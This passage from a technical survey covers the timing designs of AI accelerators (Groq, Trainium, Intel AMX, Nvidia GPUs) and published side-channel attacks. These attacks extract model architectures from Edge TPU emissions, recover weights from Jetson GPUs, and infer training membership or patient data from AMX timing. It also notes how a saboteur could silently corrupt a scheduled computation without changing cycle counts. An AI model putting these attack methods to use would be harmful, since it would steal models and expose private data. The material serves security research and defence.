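All the working memory is on the chip, so the compiler also knows how long each access takes. The memory can fill the chip's four matrix arrays with 409,600 weights in under 40 cycles, whereas the first TPU needed about 1,350 cycles to fetch 65,536. But the memory holds only 220 MiB, compared with the first TPU's 8 GiB, so larger models must be spread over many chips.

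### A load, a multiplication and a store

The compiler knows how many cycles each instruction needs to produce its result and when it needs its inputs. Abts and colleagues give this formula for the time from issuing an instruction until its whole result reaches the next unit:

T = N + d + δ

N is the number of tiles in the column, d is the instruction's own delay, and δ is the number of cycles the result takes to travel.

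Suppose a program multiplies 320 numbers x by 320 numbers y, pair by pair, and stores the results. The paper doesn't list individual instruction delays, so the delays here are only illustrative. A read takes 5 cycles. The x values then take 8 cycles to reach the vector engine, and the y values take 3. The multiplication takes 4 cycles, and the results take another 6 to reach memory.

| Queue | Instruction | Starts on first 16 numbers | Starts on last 16 numbers |
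|---|---|---|---|
| Memory column holding x | Read x | Cycle 0 | Cycle 19 |
| Memory column holding y | Read y | Cycle 5 | Cycle 24 |
| Vector engine | Multiply | Cycle 13 | Cycle 32 |
| Memory column for the results | Write | Cycle 23 | Cycle 42 |

The first x values arrive at cycle 0 + 5 + 8 = 13. The compiler delays the read of y until cycle 5 so that y arrives in the same cycle as x. The first products are ready at cycle 17 and reach memory at cycle 23. Each instruction needs another 19 cycles to reach the top tile. The formula gives 20 + 5 + 8 = 33 cycles for all of x to reach the vector engine. The table numbers these cycles 0 to 32.

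Groq's compiler delays a queue by inserting an instruction that does nothing for a set number of cycles, up to about 65,000. Abts and colleagues say this is probably the most common instruction on the chip. The queues wait for a signal only at the start of a program, when all but one of them pause and the remaining one releases them together, which takes 35 cycles. After that, no queue checks whether another has finished.

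The hardware doesn't track where a value came from or where it is going, so a timing mistake would spoil the result without stopping the program. If the read of y started one cycle late, the vector engine would multiply x by whatever value was passing at cycle 13. A saboteur able to edit the program could therefore ruin a computation by changing one waiting time, and every arithmetic instruction would still look correct.

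### Keeping many chips in step

*A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning* (Abts, Kimmell and colleagues, 2022) extended the fixed schedule to systems of up to 10,440 chips. Groq's compiler assigns every 320-byte vector to a link and a time before the program starts, so the sender doesn't wait for a request. In an ordinary network, by contrast, switches choose a route for each packet as it arrives and hold packets back when a link is busy.

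Each chip has its own clock, however, and the clocks drift apart. Every chip therefore keeps a small counter and regularly exchanges its value with its neighbours. To measure the delay on a link, one chip sends its count, the neighbour returns it, and the first chip compares the returned count with its current one. Abts and colleagues measured seven links 100,000 times each and found an average delay of about 217 cycles, with individual measurements from 209 to 228.

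One chip's counter serves as the reference, and the others adjust theirs to match. During a long program, all the chips periodically pause for a set number of cycles, adjusted for clock drift. If the pause is 100 cycles and a chip's clock has run 3 cycles ahead, that chip pauses for 103. This realigns the chips, apart from small variations in link delay, so timing between chips is slightly less exact than timing inside one.

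The links in Groq's network carry extra bits that let the receiver correct small errors. Many networks resend damaged data instead, but on Groq's the second copy would arrive too late for the schedule. If the damage is too great to correct, the receiver flags it and the software runs the whole inference again.

The schedule also makes semaphores like Trainium's unnecessary. Processors that exchange data through shared memory normally need a flag to show when the data is ready. Abts and colleagues point out that their system doesn't need one, because the compiler has already fixed the order of every read and write.

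### Groq's design at Nvidia

Nvidia now builds chips to this design. It paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology in December 2025, and Ross became its chief software architect, according to 财联社's *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026). Nvidia announced in August 2026 that the resulting system, Groq 3 LPX, was in full production. Nebius was the first AI cloud company to adopt it and planned to start using it before the end of the year.

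The chip still has separate matrix, vector, data-moving and memory blocks, and still works on 320-byte vectors. Nvidia says the chip has 500 MB of on-chip memory and the compiler still controls the timing of instructions. A rack holds 256 chips, and Nvidia describes a schedule across all of them that is fixed to the clock cycle. ServeTheHome reports from the Hot Chips conference that the chip is fully deterministic and has no branching.

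The system around the Groq chip is less predictable. Nvidia pairs these racks with its Rubin GPUs, which read the prompt, and the Groq chips then help generate the answer. In one arrangement, the GPUs also perform the attention step for every new token (a word or piece of a word) and exchange intermediate results with the Groq chips. The compiler can fix the timing of the Groq chips' work, but presumably not when the GPUs' results arrive. A later chip, the LP40, is due in 2028 with support for NVLink, Nvidia's chip-to-chip connection. ServeTheHome says it is not yet clear whether NVLink will connect the Groq chips only to each other or also to GPUs.

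### What an observer or checker gains

AWS's guides, Groq's two papers and Nvidia's posts are about performance, and none reports an attack on these chips or a security evaluation. They include useful timing measurements, but most of the security consequences have to be inferred from the design.

The best view of Trainium's instruction stream comes from its profiler, which AWS says developers can use to record a detailed trace of the instructions executed on the chip. When the engines' timelines are compared, a gap on the scalar engine that ends just as the vector engine finishes would probably be a semaphore wait. A multiplication followed by a row search, exponentials and a division would be recognisable as a softmax, and the time each instruction took would give clues to the table sizes. The trace therefore contains sensitive information about a model. It could also help an outside inspector,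 but only if the inspector trusted whoever recorded it.

Semaphores make it harder to predict how long a Trainium program will take. If data arrives late, the engines wait and then produce the correct answer a little later. AWS describes its timing rules as general guidance and offers none for the GpSimd engine. The two cores on the first Trainium also share external memory that delivers 820 GB per second, while their DMA engines could together request about 930 GB per second. One core could therefore slow down because the other was busy. If the two cores ran different customers' programs, one customer might learn something about the other's activity from these delays.

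The Groq compiler can calculate a program's run time in advance. Abts and colleagues used their results on the image classifier ResNet-50 to project the speed of two larger versions to the exact cycle. They also ran the language model BERT-Large 24,240 times on four chips. 99% of the runs finished within 1,225 microseconds, and in most runs the compiler's estimate was within 2% of the measured time. The differences came from copying data to and from the host over PCIe.

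A run that took twice as long as expected would stand out. But 2% of 1,225 microseconds is about 22,000 cycles at the chip's nominal 900 MHz, so someone timing the job from the host could miss a lot of extra work. Cycle counts taken on the chip would be much more precise. Even an exact match wouldn't prove that the right program had run, because a saboteur could replace the weights, or give a unit extra work in cycles when it would otherwise be idle, without changing the total cycle count. A checker would have to examine the program or its answers to catch this, for instance by repeating the computation.

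Error correction offers some protection against changes in memory. Groq's first chip stores 9 check bits with every 128 bits, corrects any single flipped bit and detects two. The check bits protect instructions as well as data, and the chip records each correction. But they are designed to catch accidental changes, and anyone who can write to the memory normally gets valid check bits for the new contents.

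Timing attacks that rely on data values affecting execution time should mostly fail on Groq's chip. Abts and colleagues avoided shortcuts such as skipping zeros so that both execution time and power use would be deterministic. On Trainium, the documented execution times of ordinary instructions depend on table sizes and number formats, so they also reveal little about individual values. But Trainium programs can branch and run arbitrary code on the GpSimd engine, so their timing may depend on the data.

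Abts and colleagues plotted the power their chip drew while running ResNet-50, layer by layer, and the plot has spikes where all four matrix arrays work at once. They published it to explain performance, but it suggests that an attacker who could measure the power would see some of the model's structure. The current also varies with the data being processed, even when the schedule is fixed. Exact timing might help such an attacker, because attackers often average many runs to remove noise from power measurements, and averaging is easier when the same operation happens in the same cycle every time.

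Groq's first chip has no external memory for an attacker to probe, but cables carry intermediate results between chips. Abts and colleagues don't mention encrypting this traffic. If it is unencrypted, an attacker who tapped a cable and had the compiler's schedule could identify every vector by its arrival time.

A remote customer of the new Nvidia system sees only how fast the answers arrive. The testing company Artificial Analysis measured 3,382 tokens per second with prompts of 10,000 tokens and 3,431 with prompts of 100,000, so the customer can infer almost nothing about a prompt's length from the speed. The speed can still depend on the content. On a set of coding questions, Nvidia measured a median of 4,767 tokens per second, but a fifth of the answers came at more than 5,520. Nvidia doesn't explain the spread. One possible cause is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts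 several tokens ahead and a larger one accepts or rejects them. The larger model accepts more of the drafted tokens when the text is predictable, so predictable text comes out faster even when every chip runs exactly on schedule.

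## Google's Edge TPU: recovering a model from its electromagnetic emissions

The power plot that Groq's engineers published suggests that someone measuring a chip from outside could work out the structure of the model it is running. Researchers at North Carolina State University have done this with Google's Edge TPU, a small chip that runs trained models in phones and other devices. It performs 4 trillion operations per second on about 2 watts. Google also sells it on circuit boards under the name Coral, so an attacker can buy one to study.

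In *TPUXtract* (2025, published online in December 2024), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues reported the first successful extraction of a model from the Edge TPU. They placed a probe over the chip and recorded its electromagnetic emissions while it ran a model. From these recordings they recovered the type and settings of almost every layer, but not the weights.

### Recognising layers without reading instructions

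Google provides a compiler for the Edge TPU but has not disclosed the chip's instruction set or internal design. The attack can still recover models because it doesn't decode instructions. Anyone can compile their own model, run it on an Edge TPU and record the electromagnetic pattern that each type of layer produces. The chip runs the same compiled sequence every time, so a matching layer in someone else's model produces a very similar pattern.

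The emissions also revealed the chip's clock speed, since they were strongest at 500 MHz. The researchers checked this against Google's advertised performance. If the matrix unit is a 64×64 grid, it performs 4,096 multiplications and 4,096 additions per cycle, which is 4.1 trillion operations per second at 500 MHz.

The attacker needs physical access to the device while it runs the target model. They must also be able to run other models on that device or, according to NC State's press release *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, on another of the same type. They have to supply inputs of the right size and know what software the device uses to run models. They don't need administrator rights or the model's outputs.

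Kurian and colleagues drew up a list of the layers they might find:

| Layer type | Settings that vary | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution: slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image | Number and size of filters, step, treatment of edges, activation function | 9 × 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 432 |
| Depthwise convolution: a cheaper version that filters each channel separately | Filter size, step, edges, activation function | 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 |
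| Pooling: shrinks an image by summarising small areas | Area size, step, edges, average or maximum | 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 |
| Fully connected: every output depends on every input | Number of outputs, activation function | 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 |

This makes 5,528 options for each layer. The researchers recorded a pattern for every option and slid it along the target's recording, calculating at each position how closely the two curves rose and fell together. The best match showed the layer's settings and where the layer began.

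A layer's pattern also depends on the layers before it. For example, a pooling layer processes four times as much data after a convolution with 32 filters as after one with 8, so its emissions look quite different. An attacker who tried to match whole models would therefore need a pattern for every combination of layers. For ten layers with 1,000 options each, that would be 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ patterns.

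The researchers avoided this by working through the model one layer at a time. Once they had identified the first layer, they built test models that began with it and differed only in the second. Ten layers with 1,000 options each then take 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 comparisons. For a real network with 63 layers and 5,528 options per layer, the total is about 348,000.

Recovering each layer took about three hours, most of it spent recording the test patterns. At that rate, the 63-layer network takes eight days and the largest in the study, with 242 layers, takes a month. Earlier attacks used a neural network trained in advance to recognise layers, so they could identify only the configurations in its training data.

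### What the 99.91% covers

Kurian and colleagues tested 18 vision models with 28 to 242 layers. They recovered every setting in 14 of them, and the average accuracy was 99.91%. The mistakes in the other four were small. In MobileNet V2, for instance, they got one of 308 settings wrong, mistaking a fully connected layer with 965 outputs for one with 963.

This score doesn't cover all the connections between layers. In 17 of the 18 models, some layers add or join the outputs of two earlier layers. One output comes from the layer immediately before, but the recording doesn't show where the other comes from. For additions, the researchers could identify the source by setting the weights of each candidate layer to zero and looking for weaker emissions. The attacker must be able to alter the target model to do this, and it didn't work for layers that join outputs. For the accuracy test, the researchers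 assumed the attacker would guess these connections correctly. A wrong guess didn't stop them from identifying the layers that followed.

The attacker gets a detailed plan of the network but still has to find suitable data and train new weights, so NC State goes too far in describing the result as effectively a copy of the model. The plan is most valuable when a developer has designed an unusual architecture. If a product uses a well-known one, the attack mostly reveals which one it is.

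The researchers reported the weakness to Google. They suggest disrupting the matching by running dummy operations at random points or by running other work at the same time. They did not test either countermeasure.

### Structure, weights and inputs on other chips

Nvidia uses NVDLA, its open-source accelerator design, in some of its Jetson computers. Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, in *AI Attacks AI*, adapted NVDLA to a board made for side-channel tests and trained neural networks to interpret its power draw and timing. They recovered the layer types and settings of LeNet, a small image classifier, with more than 95% accuracy. Like the Edge TPU attack, theirs needs physical access and doesn't recover weights.

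Yan, Lou and colleagues (2023) attacked NVDLA remotely in *MERCURY*, using a sensor circuit on the same chip as the accelerator. Gupta and colleagues point out that this limits the method mainly to configurable chips that several cloud customers share, where an attacker can install such a circuit.

Weights are harder to recover. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that an attacker can sometimes identify a network's layers from a single power measurement, whereas finding weights takes statistics on many carefully aligned measurements. The statistical attack works because a chip builds up each result in steps:

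new sum = previous sum + weight × input

An attacker who knows the input and the previous sum can predict how strong the emissions should be for each possible weight. The prediction often depends on how many bits of the new sum are 1. For example, if the previous sum is 0 and the input is 3, a weight of 5 gives 15, or 1111 in binary, while a weight of 4 gives 12, or 1100. The weight of 5 should therefore produce a slightly stronger signal. One measurement is far too noisy to show this, but over many inputs the predictions for the correct weight fit the measurements best.

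In *BarraCUDA* (2023, presented at USENIX Security in 2025), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues used this approach on the GPUs in two small Jetson computers. They already knew the network's architecture. On the older GPU they recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image classifier, using up to 20 million recordings that took ten days to collect. On the newer one they recovered 316 parameters from the first layer.

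The newer GPU was harder to attack partly because a single instruction multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds up the results. In most layers, an attacker therefore has to guess four weights together, which makes 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) combinations instead of 256. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

AMD-Xilinx encrypts the design of its Deep Learning Processing Unit (DPU), but the finished circuit still gives off emissions. Gongye, Luo and colleagues used these emissions to recover a network's structure and the weights of its first two layers (*Side-Channel-Assisted Reverse-Engineering of Encrypted DNN Hardware Accelerator IP*, 2024), according to the comparison of attacks in *TPUXtract*.

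An attacker may also want the data that a device is processing. In *Leaking at the Edge* (2026), Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstructed input images from an Edge TPU's emissions by feeding the measurements to a generative neural network. Such a network can add plausible details that weren't in the measurements, so even a convincing image may not be accurate in every detail. But the attack shows that the emissions depend on the input as well as the layers, which is a serious problem for a device that handles faces or medical scans.

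These results are difficult to compare. In *SoK*, a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues found that the attacks depend heavily on the platform and rely on different assumptions about what the attacker can do. A high success rate on one chip is therefore a poor predictor of success on another.

### Data centre chips and very large models

In April 2026, Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, reviewed the evidence on side-channel attacks in the blog Computer Architecture Today. He concluded that attackers have recovered models' architectures, but that no existing side channel can reliably recover the weights of a model with billions of them.

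In *BarraCUDA*, finding one weight took about six minutes once the recordings were ready. At that rate, a billion weights would take 11,400 years on one machine, or a little over a year on 10,000 machines. The attacker wouldn't need a billion sets of recordings, because the same recordings serve for many weights. A rich attacker could perhaps afford the computing, so the bigger uncertainty is whether the measurements would be good enough. Horvath and colleagues expect their attack to extend to data centre GPUs, but did not try it. These GPUs have many more processors, and the attacker might need several probes to cover them.

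In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered weights from Tensor Cores, the matrix units in Nvidia's GPUs. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and the threads in a group often use the same weights. The new method predicts the emissions of the whole group, whereas earlier attacks predicted those of one thread and treated the rest as noise. The target was still a two-layer network on a small Jetson computer.

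Horvath and colleagues also picked up emissions from a desktop RTX 4090 GPU running a language model, from a metre away and through glass. They call this part of their work exploratory. It suggests that an attacker might not have to open the machine, but it falls far short of copying a complete language model.

Some attackers need to recover far fewer weights than the full model contains. Many developers adapt a public model with a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin tables to adjust each large table of weights. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the thin tables might be 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which is 65,536 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in the full table. An attacker who already has the public model only needs to recover the thin tables.

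Rakin suggests that an attacker may not need the exact weights either. A copy that gives the same answers as the original on the inputs that matter to the attacker could be enough. Side channels might reveal general facts about the weights, such as how many are zero or what number format they use, which could help the attacker train the copy. Training it this way would usually require some of the original training data, which the attacker may not have.

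The Edge TPU attack would also need more work before it could work on data centre TPUs. Kurian and colleagues expect it to transfer to other devices with small changes, but they tested only one type of chip. Their list of layers doesn't include attention. The Edge TPU processes one input at a time, while a data centre TPU may process hundreds at once and share a model with other chips. An attacker inside a data centre might have easier options than a probe, such as reading a GPU's commands on the bus or timing a matrix unit built into a shared processor.

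### A defence that needs no branches

Devices in the field are already exposed, and their owners can't redesign the chips. Engineers normally protect a computation from power and electromagnetic attacks by shuffling the order of its steps or by masking, which mixes random numbers into the data and removes their effect later. The Edge TPU supports neither. It has no conditional instructions and doesn't accept custom ones, and its multipliers work in parallel, so software can't reorder the individual multiplications.

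Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *No TPU Left Behind*, instead change the weights between runs. They train several versions of each layer that do the same job with different weights. For each small batch of training examples, they pick one version of each layer at random and update only those versions, so each version learns to work with any version of the other layers. They also add a training penalty for versions that are too similar. Three versions of each of ten layers give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible models.

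An ordinary program could choose a version with an "if" instruction. The Edge TPU has to do it with arithmetic, using a one-hot vector, which is a list containing a single 1 and otherwise zeros. Suppose a layer has three versions, and two of the weights in each are:

X = (4, −2), Y = (5, −1), Z = (3, −3)

To select Y, the model receives the vector (0, 1, 0) as an extra input. The chip multiplies each version by its entry and adds the results:

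0 × (4, −2) + 1 × (5, −1) + 0 × (3, −3) = (5, −1)

The instructions are the same whichever version the vector selects. But the vector has to stay secret, because an attacker who learned it could sort the recordings by version and analyse each version separately.

Convolutions need a different arrangement, because the Edge TPU's compiler insists on knowing their weights in advance. The chip therefore performs the convolution with all three versions, in random order, and applies the vector to the outputs:

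0 × conv(X) + 1 × conv(Y) + 0 × conv(Z) = conv(Y)

All three sets of weights pass through the chip on every run, and the attacker doesn't know which is which. The chip also does three times as much work for that layer.

### Measuring the leakage

Kurian and colleagues tested the defence by making two sets of recordings, one with the same input every time and one with random inputs. If the emissions don't depend on the data, the two sets should look alike. Welch's t-test measures the difference at each moment:

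t = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f²/N_f + σ_r²/N_r)

Here μ is the average signal, σ² is its variance (how much it varies between recordings), N is the number of recordings, and f and r stand for the fixed and random sets. By convention, a t above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a sign of leakage. Changing the weights at random makes the signal vary more from run to run, which increases the denominator and brings t closer to zero.

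For example, suppose the two averages differ by 0.1, each variance is 1 and each set has 10,000 recordings. Then t is 7.1, a clear leak. If random weights raise both variances to 4, t falls to 3.5 and the device passes. But if the tester makes 40,000 recordings per set, t returns to 7.1. So a pass only means that the tester found no leak with that number of recordings.

The researchers also derived an upper limit for t:

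t ≤ K / √(A × (V − 1)/V × d² + B)

V is the number of versions, d is the distance between the two most similar ones, and K, A and B depend on the chip and the measurements. Each added version helps less than the last, because (V − 1)/V rises only from 0.5 with two versions to 0.875 with eight. Going from two to eight lowers the limit by at most 24% if d stays the same. Making the versions more different has more effect. Once the variation between versions outweighs the other noise, doubling d halves the limit.

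The table shows the highest t in each layer of three models. The researchers used two versions per layer in the digit classifier and the small image classifier, and three in EfficientNet, a larger image classifier.

| Model | Layer | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | First fully connected | 155 | 152 |
| Digit classifier | Second fully connected | 312 | 101 |
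| Small image classifier | First convolution | 207 | 186 |
| Small image classifier | Second convolution | 542 | 280 |
| Small image classifier | Third convolution | 461 | 184 |
| Small image classifier | Fourth convolution | 318 | 178 |
| Small image classifier | Fully connected layers | 272 | 20 |
| EfficientNet | First convolution | 511 | 146 |
| EfficientNet | Second convolution | 285 | 146 |

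Most layers leak much less, but t remains far above the threshold of 4.5 for all of them. The researchers came closer to the threshold with a digit classifier that had eight versions per layer and a much stronger penalty for similarity. For most of its second layer, t fell below 4.5, although the peak was still slightly above. This test used 20,000 recordings, whereas the digit classifier results in the table come from 100,000. With 100,000, t would be about 2.2 times as high. The attack on the older Jetson GPU needed up to 20 million recordings, so an attacker who collected that many might still recover some information.

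The defence reduces accuracy only slightly but adds a lot of time. EfficientNet's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 87.1%, while each run took 62 milliseconds instead of 20. The two smaller models took 2.6 and 3.4 times as long to run and more than doubled in size. With eight versions, the digit classifier took 30 times as long to train.

To limit the overhead, the researchers protected only the first two layers of EfficientNet, which the *BarraCUDA* attack had targeted on a Jetson. The next three layers also leaked less because their inputs now varied from run to run, but their own weights stayed fixed. Because the defence doesn't hide the model's input, it is unlikely to stop an attacker from reconstructing images. The unprotected input probably also explains why the first layers of the two smaller models barely improved.

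It doesn't hide the architecture either. Kurian and colleagues assume the attacker already knows it. In their recordings, each protected convolution appears as two or three separate blocks, one for each version. Someone repeating the *TPUXtract* attack would probably have to add these blocks to the list of possible layers, but wouldn't need to know which version the chip had used.

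## Intel AMX: matrix instructions inside an ordinary processor

The accelerators described so far are separate chips that receive their work from a host. Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) instead use matrix units inside the processor's own cores, which Intel has built into many of its Xeon server processors since 2023. A program uses these units through a few extra instructions mixed in with its ordinary ones, so no driver has to deliver a separate instruction stream. But programs that take turns on a core also take turns on its matrix unit, and one program can find out whether another has been using it.

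### Configure, load, multiply and store

AMX gives each core eight registers called tiles. Each tile holds 1 KB, arranged as up to 16 rows of 64 bytes. Intel's *Code Sample* multiplies a 16×64 table of 8-bit numbers by a 64×16 table. The program first asks Linux for permission to use the tiles, then executes these instructions:

| Step | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Configure | LDTILECFG | Reads a 64-byte description of the tiles' sizes |
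| Load | TILELOADD | Copies a block of numbers from memory into a tile |
| Multiply | TDPBSSD | Multiplies two tiles and adds the results to a third |
| Store | TILESTORED | Copies the results back to memory |
| Release | TILERELEASE | Clears the tiles and their configuration |

Each of the 16 × 16 = 256 results is the sum of 64 products, so the single multiply instruction performs 16,384 multiplications. Every input in Intel's example is 2, which makes every result 64 × 2 × 2 = 256. At AMX's peak speed of 1,024 multiplications per cycle, the arithmetic takes 16 cycles. For larger tables, the program repeats the load and multiply steps in a loop.

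The first TPU could start 13 million multiplications with one instruction, while AMX would need 800 instructions for the same work. Between any two AMX instructions, the program can run ordinary code, including an "if" that decides whether to run the next one. This makes AMX convenient for models whose steps depend on the data.

When the operating system switches a core from one program to another, it saves the first program's registers and restores them later. Intel's processor manual specifies that saving the tile data covers all 8 KB, so no leftover numbers should be visible to the next program. But the saved data doesn't include the matrix unit's power state, so the next program starts with the unit in whatever power state the last one left it.

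### The delay after an idle period

Processors save energy by cutting power to idle circuits, a technique called power gating, but those circuits then need time to power up again. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) found that Intel's processor powers down the AMX unit in stages, which Intel had not documented. A matrix multiplication took about 50 cycles if the program had just used the unit. After increasingly long idle periods, it took 600, 6,000, 9,000 and finally 20,000 cycles (about 10 microseconds). The whole processor drew 142.1 watts with the unit fully powered and 138.5 watts in the deepest stage.

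To test other explanations, the researchers fixed the processor's clock speed, changed the numbers in the tiles, varied the power limit and tried two operating systems. The five different delays remained each time.

A program can therefore time its own matrix multiplication to learn whether any program has recently used the AMX unit on that core. It needs no special permissions or access to the other program's memory. The delay also appeared when AMX ran inside an enclave protected by Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment. SGX protects memory contents but doesn't hide the unit's power state.

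Researchers had to place a probe over the Edge TPU to detect when it was multiplying. With AMX, ordinary software can detect something similar by sharing a core with the program that is multiplying, though the information is much cruder because the delay shows only how recently the unit was busy. It would also be of little use if every input led to the same sequence of multiplications.

### From an idle unit to the training data

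Some models do more work for some inputs than for others. An early-exit model computes a confidence score partway through and stops if the score is high enough. A mixture-of-experts model sends each input to one or a few of several smaller networks, called experts, which may differ in size. Confidence scores tend to be higher for examples from a model's training data, so an early-exit model is more likely to stop early on those examples, after which the matrix unit sits idle and powers down.

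This makes membership inference possible, which is finding out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker must already have the record, so the title of NC State's press release, *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data*, overstates the result. Still, the attack could reveal that a hospital's model was trained on a certain patient's scan, or a company's model on a copyrighted book. Most earlier methods relied on the model's confidence scores, which many services now hide, but GATEBLEED needs neither the scores nor the model's answer.

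Developers can protect an early exit against ordinary timing attacks by padding the short route with instructions that do nothing, so that every input takes the same time. But the padding doesn't use the matrix unit, which still powers down. Kalyanapu and colleagues tested this on a six-layer classifier of handwritten digits whose two routes took essentially the same time, and identified an input's route with 99.72% accuracy.

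The membership test used a 24-layer language model that stopped after layer 12 if it was confident enough. The test correctly identified 78% of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 81%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

How useful this is depends on how many of the tested records were in the training data. If half were, 78 ÷ (78 + 16) = 83% of the records the attack flags would be training records. If only one in 100 were, then out of 10,000 records, the attack would flag 78 of the 100 training records and 1,584 of the other 9,900. Fewer than 5% of the flagged records would then be training records, so a flag alone would be weak evidence in a copyright case.

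The attacker must also be able to query the model and run a program on the same core. The model must use AMX, and the amount of work it does must depend on its confidence. Kalyanapu and colleagues found more than a dozen places in popular machine learning software where a private decision determines whether AMX runs, but most of these are only candidates for an attack. In a 2026 follow-up, also called *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues say that such code is necessary for the attack but not sufficient.

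The follow-up also describes the membership test differently, attributing the 81% to a model with two experts of deliberately unequal depth, in which training examples went disproportionately often to the smaller one. It calls the result an upper bound for that routing method and level of noise. The training set had only 784 English sentences, which a model might memorise far more thoroughly than a large model memorises its training data. One of the follow-up's tables labels the target a billion-parameter model, but the dimensions in the original paper imply about 9 million weights in the 24 layers.

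The attack correctly identified which expert handled an input every time when one expert had at least eight more layers than the other. Its accuracy fell to 69% with a difference of three layers and to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, with a difference of two. Many mixture-of-experts models have experts of equal size, so this version of the attack would probably reveal little about them.

The long delay can also make other attacks easier. Spectre attacks read secrets from the traces left by wrong branch guesses. Over a busy network, these traces usually change the response time too little for an attacker to notice. Kalyanapu and colleagues used the AMX delay as the trace instead and recovered about one bit every 15 seconds. The attack works only if the server runs code with a suitable weakness.

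### Timing that depends on the numbers

AMX's speed also depends on the numbers it multiplies. Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025), in *THOR*, timed programs that each performed 1,000 AMX multiplications:

| Share of zeros in the tiles | Average time |
|---|---|
| None | 54,005 cycles |
| Half | 45,953 cycles |
| All | 38,747 cycles |

The unit apparently skips some work when a number is zero. Groq's designers avoided this shortcut to keep execution time fixed.

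The researchers used this timing difference to find out which of a model's weights were zero. If a weight is zero, the product is zero whatever the input, so changing that input doesn't affect the time. If the weight isn't zero, an input of zero makes the multiplication faster. By comparing response times for many inputs, they located every zero among 64 hidden weights in 50 minutes. The attacker's program could run on a different core from the model because it only had to time the model's responses.

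The attack reveals how sparse a model is (how many of its weights are zero) but not the values of the other weights. The target network also had only one layer. In a deeper network, the attacker chooses only the first layer's inputs, so later layers should be much harder to analyse. Even at the same speed, attacking a billion weights would take about 1,500 years.

In *FeatureBleed*, Asher, Dizani and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of shortcut to infer facts about people. They considered services that receive a person's identifier, look up private data about that person, run a model on the data and return only a label. Different data produces different numbers of zeros inside the network, which changes the response time. In a test on hospital records using AMX, they inferred which of ten types of surgery a patient had undergone. Their accuracy was 61%, compared with 10% for random guessing.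 Accuracy was almost the same with AVX, Intel's vector instructions, and 70% on an Nvidia A100 GPU.

It is hard to tell how much of this accuracy came from timing. The researchers trained a classifier on the response time, the model's label and the patient's less sensitive data, but compared it only with random guessing. On the A100, it identified 99% of caesarean sections. If the less sensitive data included the patient's sex and age, an attacker might have guessed many of these without measuring the response time.

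### Fixes and their costs

Intel confirmed the GATEBLEED and THOR findings. GATEBLEED had a co-author at Intel Labs, which helped fund the research. In June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update for the type of server the researchers tested. According to the follow-up, the update removes only the two deepest power-saving stages. This makes the network attack harder, but the membership attack still works and the server remained vulnerable to THOR.

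The remaining options for GATEBLEED involve making the delay the same whatever the previous program did. Kalyanapu and colleagues measured what this would cost:

| Change | Extra power | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the unit fully powered | Up to 12% | None |
| Keep it in the first power-saving stage | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Keep it in the second stage | 5% | 11.1% |
| Keep it in the deepest stage | None | 35% |
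| Power it down whenever the core switches programs (fewer than 10 switches a second) | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| The same, with about 1,000 switches a second | 11.6% | 30% |

They recommend powering the unit down at each switch. An attacker's program would then always start with a cold unit, so its first multiplication would reveal nothing about the model. This stops the membership attack but not the network attack, in which the attacker has no program on the server. A cloud provider could also give each customer separate cores, although that wouldn't prevent attacks that time a model's responses.

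Developers have fewer good options. They could put dummy matrix multiplications in the short route to keep the unit powered. They could also run every part of the model on every input, but a model that normally uses two of its 16 experts could then take up to eight times as long.

To defend against THOR, Dizani and colleagues suggest keeping the AMX unit powered, because zeros had a clearly measurable effect only when the unit had been idle. They say this uses 2.6% to 12.3% more power. A service can defend against FeatureBleed by delaying every response until the longest possible running time has passed. Asher and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 7.24% with this defense, and estimate that turning off the shortcut for zeros would double the running time.

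Intel and Nvidia confirmed the FeatureBleed findings too. They said they couldn't guarantee privacy against such attacks because the timing differences come from optimisations in their products, and they recommended software defences. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a notice about a different attack on protected virtual machines, similarly says that software can prevent that attack by following Intel's guidance.

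The evidence comes from one research group, though reviewers for the conference that published GATEBLEED verified its results using the researchers' code. The GATEBLEED and THOR experiments used a single processor model from the first generation with AMX. Two later generations of Xeon also have AMX, but the researchers didn't report tests on them. The follow-up leaves open whether matrix units in other processors have the same weakness.

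## Nvidia GPUs: commands read in the clear, then encrypted

Unlike Intel's AMX units, an Nvidia GPU in a server is usually a separate device, and the host sends it programs and data over PCIe. In 2020 researchers recorded that traffic and rebuilt three complete neural networks from it, including the weights. Nvidia has since added a protected mode that encrypts the traffic, starting with the H100. The mode hides most of what those researchers read, but outsiders have been able to check only part of it.

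### How a GPU receives its work

Programmers run kernels on Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, the company's software platform. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of the H100 by IBM Research and Ohio State University, list five kinds of data that CUDA has to deliver:

| Data | Contents |
|---|---|
| User data | Inputs and weights |
| Kernel code | GPU machine instructions, which the driver copies to the GPU's memory when the program starts |
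| Kernel arguments | Sizes, and the addresses of the inputs and outputs |
| Launch settings | How many threads to start, how much memory they need and where the kernel code is |
| Command queues | Commands that start copies and kernels |

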